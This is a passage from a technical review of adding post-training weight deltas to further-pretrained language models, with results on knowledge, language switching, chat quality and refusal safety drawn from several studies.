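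A more likely cause is that the untouched models' scores were too low. Jindal and colleagues measured 62.1 for the original base, while Meta reports 66.6 on Microsoft Azure's *Meta-Llama-3-8B* page. Some difference is normal because Meta used its own evaluation software. But if something in the set-up lowered only the untouched models' scores, the donor's other scores may be too low as well. That is another reason not to treat the small IFEval lead as an improvement.

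There is almost no evidence for small models. The paper reports no news training for any Qwen model, only an exchange of deltas between Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 at 1.5 billion parameters. Alibaba's own post-training had improved these models only slightly, raising strict IFEval from 14.1 to 15.7 in Qwen2 and from 17.7 to 22.0 in Qwen2.5. The borrowed deltas added 0.2 and 1.2 points. *Keeping LLMs Aligned Without the Cost* (2025), a summary of the research on Ishan Jindal's website, lists models of 1.5 billion parameters or fewer as unfinished work.

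The same summary puts the saving in computation at nearly 2,000 times. The paper gets its figure of 2,048 by comparing instruction tuning on 204.8 billion tokens with continued pretraining on 100 million. Reusing the delta does save computation, but this ratio doesn't measure how much, because a developer who wants the new knowledge has to run the continued pretraining either way, and adding the delta takes almost no computation. The 204.8 billion also assumes 25 million examples of 8,192 tokens each, and most instruction examples are much shorter.

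### Separate strengths for knowledge and instructions

Jindal and colleagues added everything at full strength. A few months earlier, Fleshman and Van Durme (2024), in *RE-Adapt*, had treated the strength of each part as a choice. In the notation above, their model is

θ_new = θ_base + αD + βΔ

where α scales the new knowledge and β the delta. Setting both to 1 gives the sum that Jindal and colleagues used. Fleshman and Van Durme settled on 0.5 for both, which gave good results across their models and datasets.

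They trained D on English news articles published in 2020, using a variant of LoRA instead of changing every weight. Unlike Jindal and colleagues, they tested what the models had learned from the new text, using StreamingQA, a set of 21,681 questions about the articles. They used Natural Questions, whose questions are unrelated to the articles, to detect forgetting. The models had to answer without any reference text. The scores below are the percentage of the reference answer that appears, in order, in the model's reply.

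| Model | Questions | Assistant | Assistant trained on the news | RE-Adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2020 news | 33 | 38 | 46 |
| Llama 3 8B | unrelated | 46 | 39 | 52 |
| Gemma 7B | 2020 news | 20 | 31 | 33 |
| Gemma 7B | unrelated | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| Mistral 7B | 2020 news | 29 | 36 | 37 |
| Mistral 7B | unrelated | 33 | 27 | 37 |

Llama 3 gained more than Gemma or Mistral. It learned more from the news than the assistant trained directly on it, and it got better at unrelated questions instead of worse. For Gemma and Mistral, the advantage on news questions was only one or two points.

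Some of RE-Adapt's advantage comes from weakening the post-training delta, regardless of where the model learned the news. When Fleshman and Van Durme weakened the delta in the original Llama 3, without any news training, its score on unrelated questions also rose. They take this as a sign that post-training obscures some of what the base model knows. The assistants trained directly on news kept their post-training at full strength, so they differed from RE-Adapt both in where the news was learned and in how strong the delta was. A fairer test would have weakened the delta in those assistants too.

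A reply also gets full marks if the reference answer appears anywhere in it, regardless of format. Fleshman and Van Durme had good reason for this, since assistants tend to answer in full sentences, but it means RE-Adapt's results can't show whether a half-strength delta still produces a well-behaved assistant.

İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruct Models for Free*, measured how a weaker delta affects performance by scaling the deltas of 18 models without changing the bases. They tested each model on 21 language tasks with worked examples in the prompt, and every model did best with its delta below full strength. Llama 3 8B scored 58.3 at full strength and 61.9 at half strength, but its win rate fell by 15.8 percentage points on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers to open-ended requests. The trade-off was easier for larger models. At a scale factor of 0.625,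 Llama 3 70B's task score rose by 4.9% and its win rate fell by at most 1%, both in relative terms.

These results suggest an easy experiment on the GSM8K problem, which is to try a scale factor somewhat below 1. İrsoy and colleagues point out that long conversational replies are hard for a program to parse, and their tasks, like GSM8K in the news study, show the expected format through examples. The smaller scale factor might have recovered part of the strict score while lowering chat quality somewhat.

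The delta also seems to contain a lot that question answering doesn't need. Fleshman and Van Durme compressed it with a low-rank approximation that kept half of its variance. For Llama 3, the compressed delta had 19.2% as many parameters as the full delta and scored within a point of it on both news questions and unrelated ones. This fits the idea that many directions in weight space are nearly flat, at least for short factual answers.

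### Training the base or the assistant

In *Rethinking Full-Weight LoRA with Domain and Task Adapter Scaling for Question Answering*, Guerra, Paes and colleagues (2026) scaled the adapter that carried the new knowledge and left the post-training delta at full strength. They trained LoRA adapters for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on about 17,000 Portuguese reports from oil-well drilling, split into some 95,000 overlapping sequences of 1,024 tokens, for slightly more than one pass. For each model, they trained one adapter on the base and another on the assistant, then applied each to the assistant. Both assistants answered questions about drilling better with the adapter trained on the base, at every checkpoint.

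The drilling adapter again worked best below full strength, at a scale factor of 0.3 for Qwen and 0.4 for Llama. At those strengths, BERTScore, which measures how closely the wording of a reply matches a reference answer in meaning, was 71.9 for Qwen and 68.5 for Llama, compared with 68.8 and 63.2 at full strength. Qwen at full strength scored no better than the assistant without the adapter, and Llama scored worse. Most of the decline was in precision, which falls when a reply contains material that the reference doesn't, while recall stayed above the starting point. As with Llama 3 after news, the models kept the content but answered in a worse form.

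Guerra and colleagues used the test questions to choose both the checkpoint and the scale factor, which inflates their best scores. A second adapter reached 75.7 for Qwen and 75.5 for Llama after training on only about 320 question-and-answer examples, a count inferred from the batch sizes. For a developer with one narrow use, a few hundred labelled examples may help more than thousands of unlabelled reports.

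The loss from training an assistant directly on raw text varies widely. Zhang, Mai and Flek (2025), in *IKnow*, trained every weight of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 assistant on news articles by next-token prediction, and its score on questions about them fell from 34.7 to 0.2. The same training on scientific papers barely changed its score, from 39.5 to 39.4. Training on the news with LoRA raised the news score from 34.7 to 37.2, and the smaller Qwen3-1.7B changed little with either kind of text. Zhang and colleagues ran each experiment once, so the training settings may have contributed as much to the drop as the news did.

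Some developers have to train the assistant directly, because companies don't always publish the base model, and without it they can't extract a delta. Zhang and colleagues give the example of Phi-4, Microsoft's open-weight model. They turn the new text into pairs of requests and responses, such as exercises in filling in a missing phrase, so that the assistant learns from it in its usual format. With every weight trainable, Llama's score on the news questions then rose to between 35.5 and 36.8 instead of collapsing.

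## Llama 2 after further pretraining in Chinese

Further pretraining in Chinese, unlike further pretraining on English news, changes the language the assistant has to answer in. A delta learned mostly from English conversations may work against that change. The use of deltas for new languages began with *Chat Vector*, which Huang and colleagues posted in October 2023 and published in revised form in 2024.

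The delta from Meta's RLHF-trained Llama 2 assistant replaced supervised fine-tuning and RLHF in Chinese. It was added to the model after continued pretraining in Chinese.

### The drifted bases

The main model was Llama 2 13B, further pretrained on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan. The text came from news, Wikipedia, teaching materials, government reports, academic abstracts and a dictionary. One comparison model was this further-pretrained base fine-tuned on about 80,000 Chinese prompts and responses written by GPT-4, along with some translation and summarisation data. Another was Meta's chat version of Llama 2, given the same Chinese pretraining and fine-tuning. A 7B version of the main model used different, later data.

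Huang and colleagues then tried the delta on base models that other people had pretrained further. One was Chinese-LLaMA 13B. *Efficient and Effective Text Encoding for Chinese LLaMA and Alpaca* (Cui, Yang and Yao, 2023) describes two generations of Chinese-LLaMA, the first based on the original LLaMA and the second on Llama 2. Huang and colleagues don't specify which they used, but a Llama 2 delta fits only the second.

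The Chinese LLaMA & Alpaca LLM project (2023), which developed that generation, trained it on 120 gigabytes of raw text but gives no token count. A Chinese character takes three bytes, so 120 gigabytes is about 40 billion characters. In an example from Cui and colleagues, the first generation's expanded vocabulary turns 28 characters into 16 tokens. At that rate, a rough estimate for the text is 23 billion tokens, over seven times as many as in the Taiwanese corpus.

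The project also enlarged the vocabulary from 32,000 tokens to 55,296. Llama's original vocabulary covers fewer than a thousand Chinese characters, and each missing character takes three or four tokens. According to the project's *FAQ* (2023), the developers fully trained the embeddings and the output layer but used LoRA for the rest of the network, partly to save money.

The Korean base, Llama-2-Ko, was pretrained further on even more text. Lee (2023) reports training the 7B model on more than 40 billion tokens and expanding its vocabulary to 46,336. Huang and colleagues also added a Mistral delta to Breeze, a Traditional Chinese model based on Mistral. They left out the embeddings and scaled the delta by 0.5, so this result doesn't test simple addition at full strength.

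### Chat quality

To measure chat quality, Huang and colleagues translated the Vicuna benchmark, a set of 80 open-ended questions, and used GPT-4 to grade the answers. They gave the grader GPT-4's own answer to each question as a reference worth 10 points. The safety tests used 200 Chinese prompts in each of seven categories, and GPT-3.5 classified each reply as safe or unsafe. The table gives the results for the main 13B model, and its "all" column is the average over the seven categories.

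| Model | Chat score | Unsafe, insults (%) | Unsafe, crime (%) | Unsafe, all (%) | Safety replies in Chinese (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drifted base with delta | 7.03 | 13.5 | 8.0 | 6.1 | 62.6 |
| Drifted base, fine-tuned | 6.13 | 66.0 | 37.5 | 21.4 | 99.9 |
| Drifted base, fine-tuned, with delta | 7.37 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 100 |
| Assistant trained on Chinese, then fine-tuned | 6.46 | 13.0 | 14.5 | 7.9 | 99.9 |

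The delta alone produced a better chat score than fine-tuning on 80,000 examples, and the two together scored higher still. The comparison probably favoured fine-tuning, since GPT-4 wrote the training examples and the model answers and also did the grading. The last two rows differ mainly in whether the Chinese pretraining started from the base or the assistant. As with Llama 3 after further pretraining on news, training the base and adding the delta afterward worked better.

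The delta also seems to have carried over the ability to hold a conversation across several turns, which the model couldn't have learned from the fine-tuning examples because they were all single exchanges. In one test, a user asked each model to remember the words "lightning bolt". The fine-tuned model with the delta recalled them later, but the assistant trained directly on Chinese did not. This was a single demonstration, and Huang and colleagues report no score for multi-turn conversation.

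At 7B, the donor scored 7.91 in English and 5.23 in Chinese, while the further-pretrained base with the delta scored 7.04 in English and 6.58 in Chinese. These comparisons can't separate decay of the delta from the base's loss of English ability and gain in Chinese ability.

Differences of a few tenths on this test mean little, because adding a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, can change scores by much more. It lowered the main model's score with the delta from 7.03 to 6.04, and in Korean it raised the fine-tuned model's score with the delta from 6.22 to 8.11. Without a system prompt, the delta alone scored higher than Korean fine-tuning (6.08 against 4.15), but with one it scored lower (5.56 against 5.96).

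### Safety in Chinese

The delta had its largest effect on safety. After ordinary fine-tuning, two-thirds of the main model's replies to the insult prompts were unsafe. The share was 13.5% with the delta instead of fine-tuning, and 7.5% with both. Across all seven categories, adding the delta to the fine-tuned model cut the number of unsafe replies from 299 to 47 out of 1,400.

This last comparison is the best evidence that safety training in English can carry over to Chinese. Both models had the same pretraining and fine-tuning, and essentially all their replies were in Chinese. The result for the delta alone is harder to interpret, because more than a third of that model's replies were not in Chinese and the judge was asked only whether a reply was safe. A refusal in English therefore counted as a success even if the user couldn't read it. But even if all 86 unsafe replies had been in Chinese,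 they would have made up only about 10% of the Chinese replies, less than half the rate after ordinary fine-tuning.

The delta didn't help in every category. On prompts about physical harm, 5.5% of replies were unsafe with the delta alone and 1.5% after fine-tuning. Every model gave few unsafe replies in this category, so it has little effect on the overall results.

A second test measured toxic language in continuations of about 2,200 text fragments translated into Chinese. An automatic classifier marked 8% of the drifted base's continuations as toxic. Fine-tuning lowered this to 4%, and adding the delta instead lowered it to 1%. If this fairly weak fine-tuning stands in for direct post-training, the retained share is about 175%. Training Meta's assistant on Chinese, without further fine-tuning, also gave 4%. The delta's effect remained in English, the original language, where it reduced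 the rate from 15% to 2%.

Fine-tuning before adding the delta led to more unsafe replies to disguised requests than adding the delta alone, although the combination was the safest model on direct requests. Huang and colleagues gave the models 1,000 prompts that use role play to get around a refusal. The delta alone produced 23.0% unsafe replies, fine-tuning alone 46.6%, and the combination 32.1%. Some of the delta-only model's advantage may have come from refusals in English, but Huang and colleagues don't report the language of these replies.

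### Replies in the wrong language

With the delta at full strength, Chinese-LLaMA replied in Chinese to only 65.0% of the chat questions and 20.9% of the safety prompts, and many of its replies were in English. The main model also replied in English, but less often. For example, when asked in Chinese how to obtain drugs, it refused in English. After fine-tuning, it refused in Chinese with the delta but listed ways to get drugs without it.

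English refusals suggest that Meta's post-training taught the model to decline harmful requests and to do so in English. Refusals also tend to begin with one of a few stock phrases, and once a model has written "I cannot", the rest of the sentence will almost certainly be in English. That may be why replies to safety prompts were in the wrong language more often than replies to ordinary questions.

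Later work on Llama 3 supports the idea that the habit of replying in English comes from the donor. In *InstructionCP*, Chen and Lee (2024), who had also worked on *Chat Vector*, gave Meta's 8B Llama 3 assistant 2,000 prompts in Traditional Chinese, and it answered 90% of them in English. Training the assistant on 100 million tokens of Chinese as plain text raised the share of Chinese replies from 9% to 49%. When they repeated the training with the same text inside the chat template (the turn markers), formatted as the assistant's own reply, the share rose to 99%.

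Both runs used the same amount of Chinese, so the difference in results came from the context in which the Chinese appeared. Ordinary continued pretraining teaches a model to continue Chinese text in Chinese, but it contains no examples of an assistant starting a reply, which is the point where the reply's language is determined. A base model pretrained further in this way can therefore become fluent in Chinese and still begin its replies in English after the post-training delta is added.

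The amount of new text doesn't explain which models failed. The share of chat replies in the right language was 92.5% for the main model after 3.1 billion tokens, 65.0% for Chinese-LLaMA after roughly 23 billion, and 100% for the Korean model after more than 40 billion. Vocabulary expansion is a possible cause, although the Korean model had 14,336 new tokens and replied only in Korean. The delta has entries for Llama's original 32,000 tokens but none for the 23,296 that Chinese-LLaMA added, so it could raise the output scores of English words without raising those of the new Chinese ones.

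LoRA may also explain why the replies were in English. Low-rank training may have changed Chinese-LLaMA's inner layers so little that the delta barely decayed and still made the model reply in English. Nobody has tested this, and the Korean model also differed in size and language, so comparing the two models does not isolate the effect of LoRA.

### Choosing the strength

Huang and colleagues tried to fix the problem by halving the delta. The table gives the results for Chinese-LLaMA and Chinese-Alpaca, the version the same project fine-tuned to follow instructions.

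| Model | Scale factor | Chat score | Chat replies in Chinese (%) | Safety replies in Chinese (%) | Unsafe, insults (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-LLaMA | 1 | 7.07 | 65.0 | 20.9 | 2.5 |
| Chinese-LLaMA | 0.5 | 4.61 | 100 | 99.9 | 47.5 |
| Chinese-Alpaca | 0 | 7.58 | 100 | 100 | 5.0 |
| Chinese-Alpaca | 0.5 | 7.89 | 100 | 100 | 1.5 |
| Chinese-Alpaca | 1 | 7.86 | 66.3 | 48.1 | 2.0 |

Adding the full post-training delta to Chinese-LLaMA produced good, safe replies, but often in English. Halving the delta restored Chinese replies but lowered the chat score by 2.46 points and made almost half the replies to insult prompts unsafe. A single scale factor weakens helpfulness and refusals along with the habit of answering in English.

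Even the score of 7.07 is generous. The judge was told to grade the use of Chinese, among other criteria, yet 28 of the 80 replies were not in Chinese. If the 52 Chinese replies averaged 8 points, the other 28 must have averaged more than 5 to produce that score. A user who reads only Chinese would have scored those 28 much lower.

The experiment doesn't prove that no scale factor would have worked, because Huang and colleagues tried only two. A simple model of the choice of language gives an idea of what they might have found in between. Let α be the scale factor, e the strength of the delta's push towards English and c the drifted base's preference for Chinese:

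log-odds of a non-Chinese reply = αe − c

On the safety prompts, 79.1% of replies were non-Chinese with the delta at full strength and 0.1% at half strength. If the log-odds of a non-Chinese reply equal e times the scaling factor minus c, these two measurements give e ≈ 16.5 and c ≈ 15.1. A factor of 0.8 would then produce about 12% non-Chinese replies, and 0.75 about 6%. Two points can't show whether the relationship is a straight line, and chat quality and safety at those factors are unknown. Still, a factor around 0.75 would have been an obvious next test. Huang and colleagues leave the choice of the best factor to further research.

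It is also unclear how much of the collapse at half strength came from drift. İrsoy and colleagues found that halving the delta lowers open-ended chat quality even in a Llama 3 model whose base hasn't changed. Running Llama 2 with half its own delta would have shown whether Chinese-LLaMA was unusually sensitive to halving.

### Fine-tuning first

Fine-tuning eased the conflict because Chinese-Alpaca could already answer questions in Chinese and refuse most harmful requests before the delta was added. A half-strength delta was therefore enough to reduce its unsafe replies across all seven categories from 24 to 6 out of 1,400, without changing the language of its replies. The gain in chat score, from 7.58 to 7.89, is small enough to be noise.

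Fine-tuning countered the pull towards English much less than halving the delta did. In the simple model above, fine-tuning shifted the log-odds by about 1.3, while halving the delta shifted them by about 8. With the delta at full strength, more than half of Chinese-Alpaca's safety replies were still in a language other than Chinese. Most of the improvement came from being able to use a weaker delta.

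Fine-tuning the main model on 80,000 examples raised the share of its safety replies in Chinese from 62.6% to 100%, with the delta still at full strength. Chinese-Alpaca was fine-tuned on about five million examples, in the same chat template that Llama 2's assistant uses, but still switched languages. So neither the number of examples nor the template explains the difference. The Chinese-Alpaca project used LoRA for fine-tuning too, which might have limited how much it could change the model's behavior.

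The order of adding the delta and fine-tuning may also matter. When Huang and colleagues added the delta to the 7B model and then fine-tuned it, the model scored 6.49 on Chinese chat, compared with 6.33 for fine-tuning alone and the 6.58 reported for the delta alone. These differences are too small to rank the three methods, but they don't suggest that fine-tuning last helps much.

### A comparison with full post-training

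The fine-tuning used for comparison varied widely in quality. After it, 66.0% of the main model's insult replies were unsafe, compared with only 5.0% of Chinese-Alpaca's. Its developers say they trained Chinese-Alpaca on so much data from ChatGPT that the model sometimes introduces itself as ChatGPT. That data probably included many of ChatGPT's refusals. The examples that Huang and colleagues generated with GPT-4 may have contained few harmful requests, which would have given the main model little chance to learn to refuse them.

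Neither model went through preference training in Chinese, although the delta was meant to replace both that step and fine-tuning. Cui and colleagues had left RLHF for future work, and Huang and colleagues, whose study tested the delta, were trying to avoid its cost. The study therefore shows that Meta's delta can beat modest fine-tuning and can improve a fine-tuned model's safety, but not how it compares with full Chinese post-training. Such comparisons had become more practical by the time *SambaLingo* (Csaki, Li and colleagues, 2024) adapted Llama 2 to nine languages with a process that included DPO.

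Researchers have since used the same arithmetic for other languages. *Merge and Conquer* (2026) reports that merging an assistant with a language-specific base produced models that followed instructions effectively in Basque, Catalan, Galician and Spanish. However, *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* found that when the vocabulary was expanded, adapting the assistant directly could preserve English and chat ability better than adding a delta.

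## New vocabularies, and what happens to safety

When developers add tokens for a new language, as they did for Chinese-LLaMA, a delta has no entries for those tokens and leaves them as continued pretraining made them. Developers add the tokens because models built mostly on English break text in other scripts into tiny pieces, which slows processing. Qwen2.5 needs 3.48 times as many steps to process Amharic text with its standard vocabulary as with an expanded one, according to *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data*, which introduced the ElChat method.

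Every token has a row in two large matrices. Its embedding row turns the token into numbers the network can process. Its output row, o, determines its score as a possible next token, which is the dot product o · h, where h is the network's final internal state. Adding a delta changes that state by some amount δh and changes an old token's output row by δo. The scores then change by different amounts:

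old token: o · δh + δo · (h + δh)

new token: o · δh

New tokens lack the second term, and their output rows were fitted to the internal states of a base model rather than an assistant. A developer could fill part of the gap by expanding the vocabularies of both the base and the donor before subtracting. A new token's row usually starts as the average of the rows for the pieces that previously spelled it, so the missing part of the delta would be the average of those pieces' δo. This correction is right only before training starts, and it may not fit the rows after training on hundreds of millions of tokens.

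Continued pretraining can also damage tokens that the delta does cover, such as the turn markers. It changes the layers that process them without training those layers on conversations, so a marker may no longer reliably prompt the model to start a reply.

### Two ways to build the assistant

The ElChat team compared two routes, using Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B in Amharic, Bengali, Burmese, Gujarati, Sinhala, Tamil and Telugu. A revised version of the paper adds Qwen3 14B in Amharic, Bengali and Telugu. For each language, the team added 10,000 tokens to the vocabulary and trained on 500 million tokens of web text.

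The delta can be added after expanding the base model's vocabulary and training it, or the assistant itself can be expanded and trained, then repaired by merging and copying. Merging mixes the trained layers with the original assistant's layers, and copying restores the original rows for the special tokens in the chat template. ElChat trains the assistant and uses both repairs. The table gives average scores across languages on three English tests. IFEval and GSM8K scores are percentages, and a judge model graded MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations, on a five-point scale.

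| Model | Test | Original assistant | Expanded base with delta | Assistant trained directly | ElChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | IFEval | 70 | 39 | 40 | 54 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 70 | 50 | 51 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MT-Bench | 4.19 | 3.31 | 3.37 | 3.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 73 | 38 | 34 | 47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 84 | 33 | 33 | 58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MT-Bench | 3.93 | 3.04 | 2.52 | 2.92 |
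| Qwen3 14B | IFEval | 65 | 30 | 55 | 60 |
| Qwen3 14B | GSM8K | 83 | 45 | 68 | 81 |
| Qwen3 14B | MT-Bench | 4.24 | 3.71 | 3.90 | 4.02 |

These losses are far larger than Llama 3's after further pretraining on news, perhaps partly because the ElChat tests used turn markers.

The delta was still worth adding to Qwen2.5 and Llama, whose expanded bases passed only 16% and 13% of IFEval prompts without it. For Qwen3, it raised the score only from 27% to 30%, and in Amharic the score fell from 27% to 24%.

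The damage is more striking because so little of each network had changed. To save computation and limit forgetting, the team trained only the embeddings, the output matrix, and the top two and bottom two layers. In the other layers (28 of 32 in Llama), the drifted base was identical to the original base, so adding the delta at full strength reproduced the donor's layers. Changes at the two ends of the network were enough to halve Llama's IFEval score.

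Training the assistant directly has less of an advantage over adding the delta than ElChat's scores suggest. Before any repairs, direct training worked about as well as adding the delta for Qwen2.5 and slightly worse for Llama. It was clearly better only for Qwen3. Most of ElChat's advantage on Qwen2.5 and Llama therefore comes from the repairs, which the team applied only to the directly trained models.

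Merging is also a familiar operation in another form. The team found that mixing weights along a straight line worked about as well as the curved interpolation it mainly used. With straight-line mixing, each merged layer is

θ_post + αD′

where D′ is the change that language training made to the assistant. Merging thus scales down the language update, much as Fleshman and Van Durme did with their news update. For Qwen2.5 and Llama, α was 0.7 in the outermost layers and 0.5 in the layers next to them. The expanded base with the delta is also the donor plus a language update, but at full strength. A fairer test would have scaled that update down too and restored the same special tokens.

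Expanding the vocabulary itself lowered GSM8K scores. Assistants trained on the same languages without new tokens scored 67% for Qwen2.5, 49% for Llama and 83% for Qwen3. With new tokens and no repairs, each scored 15 or 16 points lower. On IFEval, expansion raised two of the scores by three or four points and lowered the third by five. The comparison is imperfect because a new token covers more text than an old one, so the expanded models were trained on more text in 500 million tokens. It also covers only assistants trained directly. The results don't include the matching case for deltas, in which a base is trained without new tokens and then given the delta.

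### What the repairs restore

The team tested each repair separately on Llama. MGSM is a hand-translated version of GSM8K, here in Bengali and Telugu.

| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | GSM8K | MGSM | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained directly | 34 | 33 | 27 | 2.52 |
| Copying only | 34 | 40 | 37 | 2.53 |
| Merging only | 39 | 37 | 32 | 2.65 |
| Both | 47 | 58 | 46 | 2.92 |

Copying the special tokens did not improve IFEval or MT-Bench scores, but it did improve arithmetic in all three languages. The arithmetic prompts present worked examples as earlier turns in the conversation, so a model that can't interpret the special tokens may not treat those turns as examples. Merging alone improved every score slightly. Combining the two added 25 points on GSM8K, much more than the sum of copying alone (7) and merging alone (4), probably because a restored token is useful only if the model's layers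 still respond to it as they used to.

Adding the delta did beat ElChat in several cases. On MT-Bench, the Llama model with the delta scored higher in six of the seven languages. On AlpacaEval, it was slightly ahead in two of the three languages tested, but both methods won under 3% of comparisons, while the original assistant won 34%. Qwen2.5 with the delta answered 60% of the Bengali arithmetic problems correctly, compared with 46% for ElChat and 23% for the original assistant. It was also generally better at tasks in the new languages, apart from translation. With Llama, ElChat did better on all of these tasks except translation into the new language. A developer who cares mainly about the new language might therefore reasonably choose the delta for one model and not for another.

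### Safety scores that don't measure refusals

The delta also did better on two of the three tests that the ElChat team classes as safety tests. ToxiGen and ImplicitHate, translated into each language, measure whether a model assigns higher probability to harmless sentences than to hateful ones. On ToxiGen, where higher is safer, Qwen2.5 averaged 22% with the delta and 16% with ElChat.

But the original Qwen2.5 assistant scored only 9%, and the same assistant scored 20% after training on raw web text. The score probably rose because the model became better at reading the language, rather than because it became twice as safe.

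TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, is no more reliable here. The Llama assistant trained without new tokens scored 0% in Amharic and Tamil and 94% in Sinhala. The same training wouldn't make a model almost perfectly truthful in one language and completely untruthful in two others, so the score must depend largely on something else, such as a tendency to pick the same option. None of the three tests measures whether a model refuses harmful requests.

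### Assistants trained further on harmless data

There is far more evidence on what happens to refusals when developers train a finished assistant further. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates*, members of the same group (Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues, 2025) trained OLMo 2 assistants on 200 million tokens of raw text in each of five languages, without expanding the vocabulary. The average score on a set of English safety tests fell from 85.1% to 79.7% for the 7B model and from 82.1% to 73.7% for the 13B model. IFEval scores fell much further, from 67.5% to 45.6% for the 7B model and from 76.3% to 44.8% for the 13B model.

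Of the five languages, Nepali left the 7B model with the highest IFEval score (52.0%) and the lowest safety score (77.0%). Igbo left it with the lowest IFEval score (36.9%) and the highest safety score (81.6%), perhaps because that model was too damaged to give usable answers to harmful requests.

Chat quality deteriorated first. After only 20 million tokens of Igbo, the 7B model's AlpacaEval win rate had fallen from 32.6% to 17.1%, while its safety score had dropped by 1.6 points and its IFEval score by 3.

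Yamaguchi and colleagues prevented most of this damage by freezing half of the columns in each weight matrix. They chose the columns that mattered most on 500 examples from the original post-training data, based on the size of the weights and the strength of the signals passing through them. The safety scores then fell only to 85.0% and 80.5%, and the models learned the new languages about as well as before. The method requires a model that has already been post-trained, so it doesn't apply directly to a base that will receive a delta later.

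Ordinary question-and-answer data can weaken refusals too. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned two assistants on 3,000 randomly chosen harmless examples. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 2.1% to 12.7% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 3.2% to 9.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. When they instead chose examples that produced moderate gradients, the rates were 5.8% and 4.9%. The more damaging examples tended to call for very short answers, which clash with an assistant's wordier style, and training on them moved the model's predictions back towards the base model's.

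Damage may build up over several domains. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on medical, legal and coding data in turn, and a composite safety score fell from 91.4 to 43.6. The direction of this change is more believable than its size, because the starting figure is hard to accept. The composite averages a refusal rate, a TruthfulQA score and a bias score. Even with perfect scores on the other two, the model would need over 74% on TruthfulQA, well above what Llama 2 7B normally gets.

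*Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) treats the loss of safety as ordinary forgetting. The best method it tested was a form of replay that stores safety examples with the aligned model's original predictions, then trains the model to keep matching those predictions while it learns the new task.

Some models lose much less. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, tuned assistants of 1 to 2.6 billion parameters on health, legal and financial data. The share of harmful requests that the safety-aligned models failed to refuse rose by 3.3 percentage points on average. The largest rise was 10.3 points, for Gemma-2 2B on health data. Mixing safety text into the training data made things worse, raising the rate by 9.6 points on average.

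Paramkusham also tried weight arithmetic, training a separate safety adapter and adding it at half strength to each domain adapter. The failure rate hardly changed, rising by 1.3 points. This isn't strong evidence against transferring a full delta, because the adapter learned from 10,000 preferred replies in a public dataset, while the donor's post-training covers far more. An earlier version of the experiment had combined the adapters' factors before multiplying them, which gives

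(B_d + ½B_s)(A_d + ½A_s) = B_dA_d + ½(B_dA_s + B_sA_d) + ¼B_sA_s

where d is the domain adapter and s the safety adapter. The safety update therefore got a quarter of its weight instead of half, along with two cross terms that belong to neither adapter. The corrected version adds the finished products.

Scoring can cause errors just as large. Paramkusham's program detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry, but", and at first it missed those that Llama 3.2 1B wrote with curly apostrophes. The missed refusals made safety appear to collapse, and correcting the apostrophes removed this effect.

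### Refusals after adding a delta

These rates can't be applied to a delta added to a drifted base, because the base's update comes from different training. Training an assistant on harmless question-and-answer data teaches it to comply every time, and can directly reverse the weight changes that made it refuse. A base model, like the one in the news experiment, has no habit of refusing to unlearn, which is a reason to expect less damage when a delta is added.

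There are also reasons to expect a greater loss of refusals, since continued pretraining usually involves far more text than 3,000 examples and nothing in it penalises changes that will interfere with refusals later. Bach and colleagues build on earlier work describing a "safety basin", a region of weights around an aligned model in which it keeps refusing. Safety collapses abruptly at the edges of this region. If a drifted base takes the donor near such an edge, a little more pretraining could remove refusals that had seemed stable. The smooth second-order estimate of the damage from drift would not predict this.

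An expanded vocabulary could weaken safety in another way. Guo and colleagues cite evidence that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply. When the model replies in a new language, the delta may not cover those tokens. Whether this makes refusals less likely is an open question.

Huang and colleagues found that adding Llama 2's delta led to fewer unsafe replies in Chinese than modest fine-tuning did, but few later studies have run a similar test. Cao and colleagues recommend adding an existing delta after continued pretraining as a quick way to build assistants for specialist domains. They tested knowledge, reasoning, coding, tool use and instruction-following, but not refusals.

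Three related papers on specialist models repair fine-tuned assistants, so they don't test a base model that learned medicine from raw text and received its refusals afterward. *SafeMERGE* (2025) merges selected layers of a fine-tuned assistant to restore its safety after training on mathematics or medical questions, and loses less task performance than adding a safety vector throughout. *LSSF* (2026) also compares repairs by refusal rate after medical fine-tuning. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) found that medical and reasoning data did the most harm to Llama 3 8B's IFEval score, and that merging the original assistant back in recovered most of the loss. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls keeping safeguards intact while transferring clinical expertise an open challenge.

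In the missing experiment, researchers would train a base model on raw medical or legal text and save several checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they would add the old delta to one copy and run the original post-training recipe on another. They would also train the donor on the same text. OLMo 2 would suit this well because its post-training data is public, so researchers could repeat the recipe.

The tests would need harmful requests from the specialist domain as well as general ones, since a model with more medical knowledge can also give more dangerous answers. They would also need harmless clinical questions, to catch a model that has started refusing everything, and the judge would need to read whole replies. Telling a 3% unsafe rate from a 5% one with reasonable confidence takes about 1,500 prompts per model, but the standard HarmBench set that Paramkusham used has only 200.

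## A Cantonese reasoning model

The assistants in the earlier cases answer immediately. A reasoning model first works through the problem in writing, sometimes for thousands of tokens, between an opening and a closing tag. Its delta has to make the model reason this way, then close the block and give an answer.

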